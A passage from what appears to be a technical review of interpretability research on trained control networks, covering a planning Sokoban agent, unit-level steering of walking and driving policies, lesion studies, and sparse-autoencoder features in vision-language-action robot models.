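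The rules don't compare the lengths of routes, and short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner. If that is right, the network should choose a long route that has a head start. A third experiment tested this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 steps long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short instead, the shorter one won. Recordings of normal play would hardly have revealed this, because the shorter route nearly always has the advantage there.

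These experiments also changed the team's view of whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They used probes to look for a value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. The later study found competing routes. The strength of a route's activation helps determine which one the network keeps, so the same activations hold both the plan and something like its value.

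In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence for competing plans is good, but "value" has a loose meaning here, because the training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step while the activations in the path channels do not reflect a route's length.

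### Other networks and larger boards

To check whether these findings were peculiar to one training run, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks that they had trained from different random starting weights. They labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves, rather than inspecting each by eye. They found 28 to 36 box- and agent-movement channels per network, including short-term and long-term ones. The averaged extension kernels looked similar in all the networks, and most networks showed the pattern of inhibition between directions. This is good evidence that training reliably produces the same structure, although the comparison covered only labels and weights and did not repeat the overwriting tests.

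The researchers also used the account to repair a failure. The network could solve one of their test levels at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. Its last part accepts only boards of the original size, so on larger boards they replaced it with a simple probe that reads the next move from the channels. In the box-movement channels, they found that routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. The network had never needed to extend a route much further during training.

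When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the channels by 1.2, the routes lasted longer and the network solved the 40 by 40 level. The same change increased the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop.

The repair supports the idea that routes failed because their activations faded. It is weaker evidence that the plan depends only on the path channels, because the researchers strengthened every kernel that carries activity between updates or from layer to layer. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Either those kernels depend on the other channels, or changing them alone upsets the balance between the path channels and the rest.

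### Why inspection worked here

The channels are readable largely because of the network's architecture. Each channel has the same layout as the board, so the location of activity in a channel tells a researcher which part of the game it concerns. Bush and colleagues found that probes reading a single square did almost as well as probes that also read its eight neighbours, which means the information stays close to the square it describes. In Beer's circle-catching agent, by contrast, the layout of the interneurons did not indicate where an object was.

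The architecture may also make training more likely to keep directions in separate channels. The recurrent layers apply their nonlinear functions to each channel separately, so directions that shared a channel could be harder to control independently. The first part of the network, which processes the picture, has no nonlinear functions, so its individual channels have no special status. Taufeeque and colleagues had to combine its weights with those of the next layer before they could interpret them.

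Sokoban also makes labels easy to propose and check. There are only four moves, and a recording shows which one the agent later made from each square. Researchers can therefore test a proposed label on thousands of predictions, each either right or wrong. In a lane-keeping network, a neuron might combine curvature, speed and distance from the lane centre in any proportion, so researchers would have to guess the combination before testing it.

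Because a convolutional layer uses the same kernels at every square, a few weights can describe a rule for the whole board, but the rule is clearer in averages than in individual kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted each kernel connecting one "box down" channel to another, many showed the expected pattern but most did not, so someone who picked one at random would probably have missed the rule. The channels extend a route together, and the average shows their combined effect.

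Even with these advantages, finding the plan is not enough to find the rules. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues asked, but not their results. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings. They did best at finding information with probes and worse at working out how plans develop and at changing the network's behaviour. They missed the finding that the network plans from both ends.

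### Behaviour the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them in one place as not very useful, but also say their activations sometimes matter and the network seems to use them more on difficult levels. They believe these channels influence moves only through the short-term path channels, which predict the next move almost perfectly. If that is right, the account covers how the network carries out a plan better than it covers why it chooses one plan over another.

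Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for no apparent reason. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the two are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The extension kernels alone don't explain this directional bias.

The researchers also simplified the network for their analysis by largely ignoring the cell state, a second set of values stored in each recurrent layer. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%, so some of what the network does on harder levels probably depends on it.

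The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to move each box. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. The path channels show where both boxes will go, but the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Switching can also go wrong, as in one level from the 2024 study where the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and keeps exchanging the two without ever solving the level.

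## Walking and driving policies steered through single units

In the Sokoban network, the position of activity in a channel shows which square of the board it concerns. Controllers for walking robots usually have no such layout. They turn a list of joint angles and speeds into motor commands through layers of a few hundred units, and the activity of many of these units rises and falls with every step. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find units in such a network that a person can use to steer it. They took the idea from experiments in which neuroscientists electrically stimulated the motor cortex of primates and mapped which movement each area evoked.

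### Matching units to movements by frequency

Policy Dissection works on a finished policy and doesn't retrain it. It has five steps:

1. Run the policy for a few episodes (Li and colleagues used five). Record every unit's activation and every movement variable of interest, such as forward speed, height, or yaw rate, which is how fast the body turns left or right.
2. Convert each recording into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in each short stretch of time.
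3. For each movement variable, pick the unit whose spectrogram differs least from the variable's. Li and colleagues call this unit a motor primitive.
4. Use the timing of the two signals to work out whether raising the unit's output should raise or lower the variable.
5. While the policy is running, overwrite the unit's output with a constant value for as long as the movement should last.

The third step uses this formula, where SG is the spectrogram, z a unit and s a movement variable:

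difference(z, s) = ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. The chosen unit has the smallest average difference over the recorded episodes.

A spectrogram leaves out phase, so a unit that peaks just before each turn can match the yaw rate as well as one that peaks during it. The fourth step brings the timing back. If p is the average phase difference between the unit and the variable at the variable's strongest frequency, then

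ρ = 1 − |2p|/π and v = c · ρ

where v is the value to write into the unit. The coefficient ρ is 1 if the two signals move in step, 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and −1 if they are opposed. The number c sets the strength. Li and colleagues usually chose it by trying different values and watching the robot.

### Making the Ant spin

The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot. Its policy has two layers of 256 units, so each movement variable has 512 candidate units. The table shows the matching step for three of them, with invented values for the power at a slow and a fast frequency in one stretch of time.

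| Signal | Slow | Fast | Difference from yaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw rate | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit A | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Unit B | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |
| Unit C | 2.25 | 0.25 | 6.8 |

Unit A is the best match for yaw rate. If it moves opposite to the yaw rate, ρ is −1, and writing a negative value into it should increase the yaw rate. In the real policy, driving the unit matched to yaw rate made the Ant spin, and driving the one matched to forward speed made it stop. Moving sideways required driving two units, one for sideways speed and one for heading, and reversing both values reversed the direction.

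Unit C has exactly the same rhythm as the yaw rate, at half the amplitude, but the formula ranks A above it because it compares absolute power. The formula as printed includes no rescaling, so measuring yaw rate in degrees instead of radians could change which unit ranks first.

In the timing step, Li and colleagues assume that driving a unit sets how fast the movement variable changes. In a rhythmic movement, a unit that did this would run a quarter of a cycle ahead of the variable, because a swinging quantity changes fastest halfway through its swing. Then ρ would be 0, and the formula would give zero drive. Real signals are rarely offset by exactly a quarter of a cycle, and a larger c can make up for a small ρ, but some of the method's success may then come from tuning c rather than from the match.

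### Results on the road and on legs

In the driving experiments, Li and colleagues trained policies in 50 simulated scenes with about two other cars each. The 20 test scenes had about six cars, along with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A person watching the car could press a key to drive the unit matched to speed, which made it brake, or the unit matched to its distance from the side of the road, which made it change lanes. These are the averages for policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

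| Who drives | Reached the destination | Collision cost per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| Policy, with a person taking the wheel and pedals when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Policy, with a person driving its units when needed | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

Most of the improvement over the policy alone probably comes from the person's ability to recognise hazards, since taking the wheel helped nearly as much as controlling the units. Comparing the two kinds of takeover is therefore the fairest test of the units. Controlling the units worked at least as well as taking the wheel and needed about a twelfth of the input, although the count is low because the person only had to press a key at the start of each manoeuvre.

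In another experiment, a four-legged robot that could sense only its own body learned to walk over bumpy ground. Among obstacles, it travelled an average of 6.6 simulator units on its own and 16.9 when a person steered it through neurons for yaw rate and speed. A policy trained among the obstacles with a camera averaged 18.6.

Li and colleagues also worked with Cassie, a two-legged robot trained to move forward, and made it crouch, jump and do a backflip. For the backflip, they drove three units matched to height, pitch and knee force at the same time. The knees may push unequally and make the robot roll, which a fourth unit, matched to roll, can correct. They also had to set the end of the movement by hand to keep the robot from flipping again.

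### Two units that steer equally well

Li and colleagues say the driving experiment shows that their method finds "not only the correlation but causality" between units and movements. Overwriting the unit does change the movement, so in that sense they are right. But a unit that can turn a robot may contribute almost nothing to its ordinary turns. Suppose units U and V both feed the turning command with a weight of 0.6, and both average 0 during normal walking:

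| | Unit U | Unit V |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| Turning command added when driven to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Largest change when held at its average | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Forcing the units to chosen values is not enough to tell them apart. The large edit to a single activation that redirected the mouse in the maze network raised the same doubt. The tanh units in the main driving policy limit how large a forced activation can be, but even a value within those limits may be far from any the unit takes on the road.

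Many units may also produce the same movement. In a fully connected network, each unit in the last hidden layer normally has some weight on every motor, so driving almost any of them hard enough will change the motor commands, and a fair number will probably turn the robot. Li and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen units driven at the same strength, so it is hard to say how much the frequency matching helps.

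A unit that matches one feature of a robot's walk may match others almost as well, because roll, pitch and knee torque can all share the rhythm of the stride. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to make a simulated rat imitate the movements of real rats. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, they point out that inferring what a neuron does from the feature it follows is risky, because physics ties the features of movement to one another.

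Labeling a unit by the behavior it produces when steered could be misleading, as one of Li and colleagues' own examples shows. They made a two-legged walker hop by driving a unit matched to torque to a negative value, which stopped one knee from moving and left the robot hopping on its other leg. This does not show that the policy contains a hopping unit.

As further evidence, they traced the units chosen for speed and side distance in the finished driving policy back through training, and found that the match improved as the policy got better at driving. But they had picked each unit because it matched best at the end, so it would tend to match less well at earlier stages even if no unit specialised. Plotting the best match at each stage, whichever unit it came from, would avoid this bias.

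### Early lesions in robot controllers

Removing units tests whether the controller relies on them, which steering does not test. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) used this method in an early study, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*. They trained a robot to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They then divided a layer near the output into ten groups of units, removed one group at a time and compared the network's commands on 24 stored images.

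Removing a group shifted the commands in one direction, such as to the right, whatever the image showed. No single removal destroyed the network's ability to make a particular movement. Across five training runs, the groups fell into six types according to the shift they caused. Lillian and colleagues took this as evidence that different functions sit in different parts of the network, as in a brain.

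The result could have a simpler explanation. The network's units never output negative values, so a group whose weights mostly favour leftward movement adds a leftward push on nearly every image. Removing it shifts the command to the right even on a straight wire. The result therefore shows which way each group pushes, but not whether it pushes harder on wires that bend left, as a group that "turns left" should.

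Meyes and colleagues later compared the effects of damaging different layers of their pendulum and pole-balancing networks. Clamping even a small part of the second layer sharply lowered the reward in the two tasks with a moving cart, but clamping up to a third of it had little effect on the pendulum without a cart. Damage to the first layer had mattered mainly in the swing-up tasks, so they suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second represents how to control the cart.

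This is a reasonable guess, but each task had its own network, so the comparison mixes differences between tasks with differences between networks. One way to avoid this would have been to take the network that swings up a pole and then balances it on a cart, and clamp each layer during only one of the two phases. If the first layer mainly handles the swing-up, clamping it once the pole is upright should do little harm.

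### The virtual rodent's failed jump

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, intervened only at particular moments in this way. They built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and trained one network to run over gaps, forage in a maze, climb out of a bowl and perform a two-tap task, in which the rat has to touch an orb with a forepaw and touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

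The network has a recurrent core, trained to predict future reward, and a policy module of one to three recurrent layers that produces the movements. Each recurrent layer has 128 units. Merel and colleagues recorded these units' activity and the rat's joint angles, forces, movements and sensory inputs over 25 trials per task for each version of the network. Core activity typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and policy activity over fractions of a second. The recordings suggested that the core tracks the task and the policy layers organise the movement.

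To test this, Merel and colleagues studied two trained networks that reached the orb with habitual movements, such as rearing up or a spinning jump. They ranked the units by how strongly their activity changed during the movement, then clamped the top-ranked ones to their average values between the two taps. When they clamped 64 units of the final policy layer, the rat could no longer perform the spinning jump. When they clamped core units, it still jumped but sometimes missed the orb.

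They also tried to evoke movements by writing in the average sequence of activity that a layer's units go through during a natural spin, rather than a constant value. In the two-tap task this sometimes produced an extra spin, depending on the rat's posture and what it was doing. It worked more reliably in layers closer to the motors. Stimulating the core rarely caused a spin but set off sporadic dashes, like those the rat makes when searching the maze.

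The evoked spins are better evidence about the network's normal operation than a constant drive would be, because they use activity the units themselves produce. However, the experiments involve layers and large groups, and 64 units are half of a layer. Merel and colleagues do not report clamping 64 units that were less involved in the jump, so some of the failure could be due to general damage. The wiring may also explain part of the contrast. The policy layers receive sensory signals that bypass the core, so they can keep producing movements when the core is damaged, whereas the final policy layer sits directly before the output.

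### From single units to groups and built-in circuits

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing comparison with random lesions. Its simulated four-legged robot has a recurrent layer of 128 cells. With the whole layer held at its average activity, the robot still walked, but at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2.0. A researcher who tested only walking might have concluded that the recurrent cells hardly mattered.

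Rush and colleagues then pushed the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its body weight. The intact robot swung out a hind leg and recovered in essentially every trial. To find which units the recovery depended on, they ran 400 trials with eight random units removed, then removed eight more in each, and continued until none was left. Seven of the units that store the layer's memory were unusually often among those removed when the robot failed to recover. Removing only these seven cut recovery from 100% to 3%, while removing random units lowered it nearly as much only when nearly all 128 were gone.

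Another search, for units with a strong influence on the hind leg's hip motor, found only two of the seven. The other five seem to support recovery in some other way that remains unknown. The test also used only one kind of push at one point in the stride, and the robot's recovery depends heavily on timing. In some tests the recovery rate dropped from 98% to 5% when the push came 200 milliseconds later. A lesion that changed the robot's stance at the moment of the push could therefore cause a fall without damaging any recovery reflex.

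*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), a study of robots that copy movements, analyzes whole encoders. Its policies receive the movement through two encoders, one based on wavelets, which capture rhythm, and one without a fixed structure. The researchers shuffled one encoder's output among 1,000 simulated robots at every step, so the rest of the network received realistic values that belonged to another robot. The humanoid policy relied mainly on the unstructured encoder, even though the wavelet encoder could support the task when trained alone. In the four-legged robot, the unstructured encoder did better alone, but the policy trained with both came to rely on the wavelet encoder. How well an encoder works alone is evidently a poor guide to how much a policy with both encoders uses it.

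Other researchers have stopped looking for the job of each unit. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (2024) replaces walking networks with simpler models that a person can read. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides a simulated cheetah's running into phases, then uses models to find which features of its state influence which joints in each phase. While the cheetah is in the air, for example, its height and thigh angles matter most. Such models describe a policy's behavior but don't explain how its units produce it.

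Probes also remain common. *SleepWalking* (2026) reports that linear probes could still recover the direction of gravity and the shape of the ground from a late layer of a walking policy. Aldarondo and colleagues found that their network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the motor cortex and striatum of real rats better than any measured feature of the rats' movement did. In *Author Correction* (2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues raised the number of recorded neurons to 3,831 after fixing a software error, and the conclusions did not change. The comparison with rat neurons supports the network as a model of motor control, but it doesn't show what individual units do.

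Small parts of a walking controller have the clearest roles in a network whose designers built those parts in. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) bases a simulated rat's rhythm circuit on cell types that biologists have identified in the spinal cord. The circuit's connections are fixed, and training changes only the parts that link it to the senses and the muscles. In mice, removing two of the cell types, V0v and V0d, leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. Silencing both in the model likewise replaced trotting with bounding, while silencing two populations of another type, V3, left the trot intact.

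Bhattasali and colleagues also made a prediction that nobody has yet tested in animals. As they gradually weakened the model's V0 cells, the trot lasted until the cells' activity fell to about 35% of normal, and bounding had replaced it by about 10%. The model's success doesn't carry over to ordinary learned policies, because its units were labelled before training. Even in this model, the trained parts are only one of several plausible solutions.

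### Further tests for a steering unit

Researchers could apply the same standards to a unit found by Policy Dissection. ANYmal, another four-legged robot in Li and colleagues' study, would be a good subject because its policy had learned to turn on command. Li and colleagues set the turn command to zero and let an automatic controller adjust the yaw unit instead. The robot followed a target heading about as precisely as it did with ordinary commands, but responded slightly more slowly.

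To test whether the unit causes turning at realistic values, researchers could record the yaw unit during an ordinary commanded turn, then replay the recording while the robot is commanded to walk straight. If the robot turns, the unit's normal activity is enough to cause turning. If it turns only at values the unit never reaches by itself, the unit can be used to steer the robot, but it is probably not how the policy usually turns.

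Removing the unit, by holding its activity at its average, would show whether ordinary turns depend on it. If they do, the robot should turn less when commanded, and the reduction should be larger than when an equally active unit that tracks some other movement is held at its average. If nothing changed, researchers would need to remove several candidate units together to check for a backup.

Side effects can distinguish between labels that predict the same main effect. Suppose one researcher thinks a unit represents yaw rate and another thinks it bends the left front knee. Both expect driving the unit to turn the robot. If the unit represents yaw rate, the robot's height and forward speed should stay close to those of an ordinary turn. If it bends the knee, the robot should also dip at the left front corner, even when standing still. Researchers need to write down these predictions beforehand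 because almost any wobble is easy to explain afterwards.

Rush and colleagues report a side effect of this kind in their robot, which walked faster when they fixed its forward-speed signal at zero. This would be expected if the controller compares the robot's actual speed with the commanded speed and keeps adjusting to reduce the difference, although they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

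### A handle without a full account

Li and colleagues could reply that they aimed to make policies controllable, and that a way to control a policy is useful even if nobody knows how it works. Training Cassie to crouch, jump and backflip in the usual way would require designing a suitable reward for each movement, which is difficult. Policy Dissection gets these movements from an existing policy, using a few recorded episodes and some trial and error. Feedback can also compensate for crude control, as the heading test with ANYmal shows. For similar reasons, researchers have begun to steer much larger robot models through their internal features.

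I think this reply succeeds for the uses they tested.

Some participants found the four-legged robot harder to control than the car, because a stop command could tip the robot over if it was pitching forward on a downhill slope. Li and colleagues added a pitch unit to the stop command to make a forward flip less likely, but they acknowledge that their method does not theoretically guarantee safety.

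An engineer can prevent many of these falls without explaining how the unit works, by testing the stop command at many speeds, slopes and points in the stride and blocking it where the robot falls. These tests show when the command is safe only under the conditions they cover. For ice or a heavy load, the engineer would have to test again or understand how the unit slows the robot well enough to predict the result.

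## Large robot and driving models read through learned features

A walking policy like the Ant's has only 512 hidden units, so researchers can record and test every one. Newer robot models have billions of parameters. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Its designers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. They hope its knowledge of objects and words will help the robot in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

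Researchers have studied two VLAs most closely. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and builds each action from seven numbers, choosing each from 256 possible values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements over ten rounds of refinement. Both models work on tokens, such as a patch of an image, a word or part of an action. Each layer holds a separate list of activations for every token, and in OpenVLA each list has 4,096 numbers. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

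### Three features in two units

A layer may have to represent more features than it has units. If only a few features matter at any moment, the network can represent each one as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across the units, and let the patterns overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, makes units polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several unrelated features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe superposition as a major obstacle to interpreting neurons.

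Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three events: the gripper closing, the arm lifting and the gripper letting go. The network can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

closing = (1, 0), lifting = (−0.5, 0.87), letting go = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read an event, a later layer multiplies each of the two units' activations by the matching number in the event's direction, adds the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

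| What happens | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Closing reads | Lifting reads | Letting go reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifting | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letting go | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closing and lifting | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are correct when only one event happens at a time. If two happen at once, each reading is halved, and if all three do, the readings cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if the events rarely coincide.

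Unlike the directions in this layer, the individual units don't have clear meanings. Unit 1 changes during every event, so its activity trace would not suggest a single meaning. A lesion would not help much either, because setting the unit to zero erases "closing" and weakens the other two readings to about 0.75, which makes it look like a general-purpose part.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

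A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activations, without labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early example from language models. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use this version for robots:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

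αᵢ = γᵢ · fᵢ(x)

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here x is a list of activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has a direction uᵢ of length 1 and a scale γᵢ, and αᵢ is the feature's activation. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of all active features. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b, along with the directions and scales, to minimise a loss with two terms:

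loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Several other robot studies drop the second term and keep only the k most active features, for example 64 out of 32,768.

In the two-unit example, an autoencoder could use the three event directions for both encoding and decoding. It would rebuild the activations for "lifting" exactly. For "closing and lifting", it would activate two features at 0.5 each and return (0.25, 0.43), half the true activations. A better encoder might reduce this error, but some error is normal in practice.

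The loss does not require a feature to have a meaning that a person would recognise, or require the policy to use it, so features need the same tests as units.

### Naming features and clamping them

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to detect when a robot is failing and explain why. For OpenVLA, they trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, four times the number of activations in the layer. They fixed a list of concepts before looking at any activations. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others describe the upcoming action, such as "the gripper closes next".

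The researchers named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired and the feature fired at least 5% of the times the concept was true. The name then had to meet the same thresholds on new episodes. For OpenVLA, these episodes included new starting positions and a task the researchers had not used for training or naming.

To check whether OpenVLA acts through these features, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one at a time while the simulated robot attempted the unseen task. They set each feature to 1.5 times its highest value during autoencoder training. In 12 of 14 tests, the share of steps in which the arm moved the expected way rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. In those 12, clamping other features to the same multiple or adding a random direction of equal size never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points.

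These comparisons make the result stronger than those of Policy Dissection, which had no random controls. But the clamp holds a feature above its normal range at every step, so it shows only that the feature can move the arm. Zeroing the "move up" feature just as the robot is about to lift a bowl would test whether OpenVLA's ordinary movements depend on it.

The researchers fitted a direction to labelled movements, and it steered the arm about as well as the autoencoder's directions. The autoencoder's advantage is that it found its directions without labels.

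### Detecting a failure and explaining it

The failure monitor records how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. A statistical model turns this record into a failure score. On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a monitor that used all the activations. The named-feature monitor also raised half as many false alarms (3% against 6%). On a physical robot, the main versions of both monitors were not reliably better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped failing attempts after about two seconds.

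The explanations were less successful than the alarms. A language model summarizes the record in a short note, for example that OpenVLA repeatedly began to close the gripper without activating any feature for a lasting grasp. The notes mostly agreed with the record, but they gave the correct type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right.

Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which lacks some of the stages needed to distinguish the failures. The naming rule may also contribute. A feature can keep the name "bowl grasped" even if it stays off 95% of the times the bowl is grasped, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the policy has not detected the grasp. Several features can share a name, which reduces the problem. But when the physical robot stacked cups, features read at the last word of the instruction covered only six concepts,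 while a probe could read every concept on the list from the same part of the model.

### Accurate labels that give the wrong direction

In π0.5, clamping a feature accurately named for movement in the positive x direction made the robot move that way less often. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped it, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they clamped random features. Clamping a feature that they associated with the opposite direction, but too loosely to name, raised the share of steps in the positive x direction to 100%. The robot succeeded at every attempt before this second clamp and failed at every attempt during it.

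The autoencoder probably didn't cause the reversal, because probes trained on labelled movements pointed in the same wrong direction. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. I think the second conclusion is too generous, since using the name to predict the clamp's effect would have given the wrong direction. The feature may detect a movement already present in the half-refined action and limit it, much as neuron 0 limited its own activity in the Space Invaders network.

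Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, found that predictions were also an unreliable guide to the right sign when they tried to make π0.5 succeed more often. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts. They then trained linear classifiers to recognise failure from the action expert's activations, with a separate classifier for each layer and action token. The weights of such a classifier form a direction w, which they added to or subtracted from the activations r:

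new r = r ± α · (‖r‖/‖w‖) · w

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activations, from 3% to 20%. In each layer, the researchers changed only the token whose classifier had worked best on attempts held back from training. They chose α for each task by trying different values, then ran 150 further attempts.

On 15 tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. With a random direction, it was 44.0%. On a physical robot, successes rose from 12 to 22 out of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 out of 50 at unplugging a USB connector.

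Lei and colleagues chose by trial whether to add or subtract w. In six of the simulated tasks and both physical ones they added it, even though w points towards what the classifier had learned to label as failure. In one of these tasks, putting milk in a basket, adding w to the activations raised success from 19.3% to 72.7%. They suggest that the direction represents some factor that certain tasks need more of and others less, and warn that a direction can predict an outcome without causing it.

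The directions also seem to be specific to a type of failure. A direction that helped the robot grasp a bowl properly also helped in another task with the same problem. But a direction from a task in which the robot confused soup with butter reduced success in a task where it confused soup with salad dressing. The directions are useful for control, but these results don't identify what each one represents.

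### Removing one feature at a time

Researchers have to choose a feature from thousands before they can remove it. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, labelled a random sample of features by hand as general or memorized. They then trained a classifier to sort the rest using statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature fires. Most features were memorized, meaning they responded to particular training demonstrations. Steering some of the general ones changed the robot's behaviour in ways that matched their apparent meaning.

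Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found such a large share of memorized features partly because they averaged all the tokens of a frame before training the autoencoder. With an autoencoder that treats tokens separately, Ahmed and colleagues find many features whose names hold in new episodes. These are still a small share of the features in OpenVLA. In any group of tasks, at most 59 of the 16,384 features, fewer than one in 200, had names that held at new starting positions. Others may be general but respond to something that was not on the list of concepts.

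Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, chose features by linking them to events in the robot's movement. A program reduces the path of the robot's hand to a few key points, such as the start of a lift, and groups similar points into events. Features rank highly if their activity spikes or switches at these events. Jin and colleagues zeroed the top features one at a time and compared the results with those for features that were highly active throughout the task and for features chosen at random:

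| Feature zeroed | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 backbone, four layers | π0.5 action expert, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% success | 96.7–96.8% | 96.4% |
| Changes at events | 48.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 0–15.2% |
| Active throughout | 63.5% | 94.0–96.7% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Random | 68.7% | 95.8–96.3% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the features linked to events mattered most, which supports the ranking. In the backbone of π0.5, no single feature mattered much. In the action expert, the features linked to events were essential, but so were features that were always active. An always-active feature may supply a constant signal that the rest of the network depends on, so a collapse in performance when it is zeroed does not support any particular label. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, zeroing a feature harmed other tasks about as much as the task the researchers had chosen it for.

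In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found similar extremes across five VLAs. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested. But at most layers of the action expert in π0.5, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. They interpret the cases with no effect as redundancy. As with units, removing several features together would help show whether they were redundant or unused.

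Grant and colleagues also argue that single features cannot show whether a policy follows an object or goes to where the object was in training, because the two coincide in the training data. They therefore copied all of the action expert's activations in two layers from a run of one task into a run of another. π0.5 followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical robot, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres before copying the activations, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

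They conclude that the policy stores movements as absolute coordinates. However, the two layers are the last of the expert's 18, so copying their activations at every step nearly replays the recorded movement. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, which shows that the policy was using what it saw. Copying activations from earlier layers would better test where the policy stops using what it sees.

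### Features compared with raw units

Ahmed and colleagues applied their naming rule to raw units as well as features. The units were either coordinates (the numbers one layer passes to the next) or neurons inside a layer.

| Where and what | Named by features | Named by raw units |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, number of features or neurons with a name | 15–31 for actions, 13–28 for states | 0 neurons |
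| π0.5 in simulation, concepts per task | 42–53 | 13–16, by coordinates |
| π0.5 in simulation, actions at one particular step of a sequence | 6 | 1, by neurons |
| LingBot-VLA lifting a pot, action concepts | 28–29 | 18–25, by coordinates |
| LingBot-VLA lifting a pot, state concepts | 9–10 | 4, by coordinates |
| Physical π0.5, action expert's first round of refinement | 0 | 4 on each task, by coordinates |

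LingBot-VLA is another model with a separate action expert. Features did much better than raw coordinates in OpenVLA and for describing the state of the world. Their advantage was smaller for upcoming actions in the action experts, where many directions already track the movement the model is about to make. In the physical robot's first round of refinement, more concepts could be identified from raw coordinates than from features.

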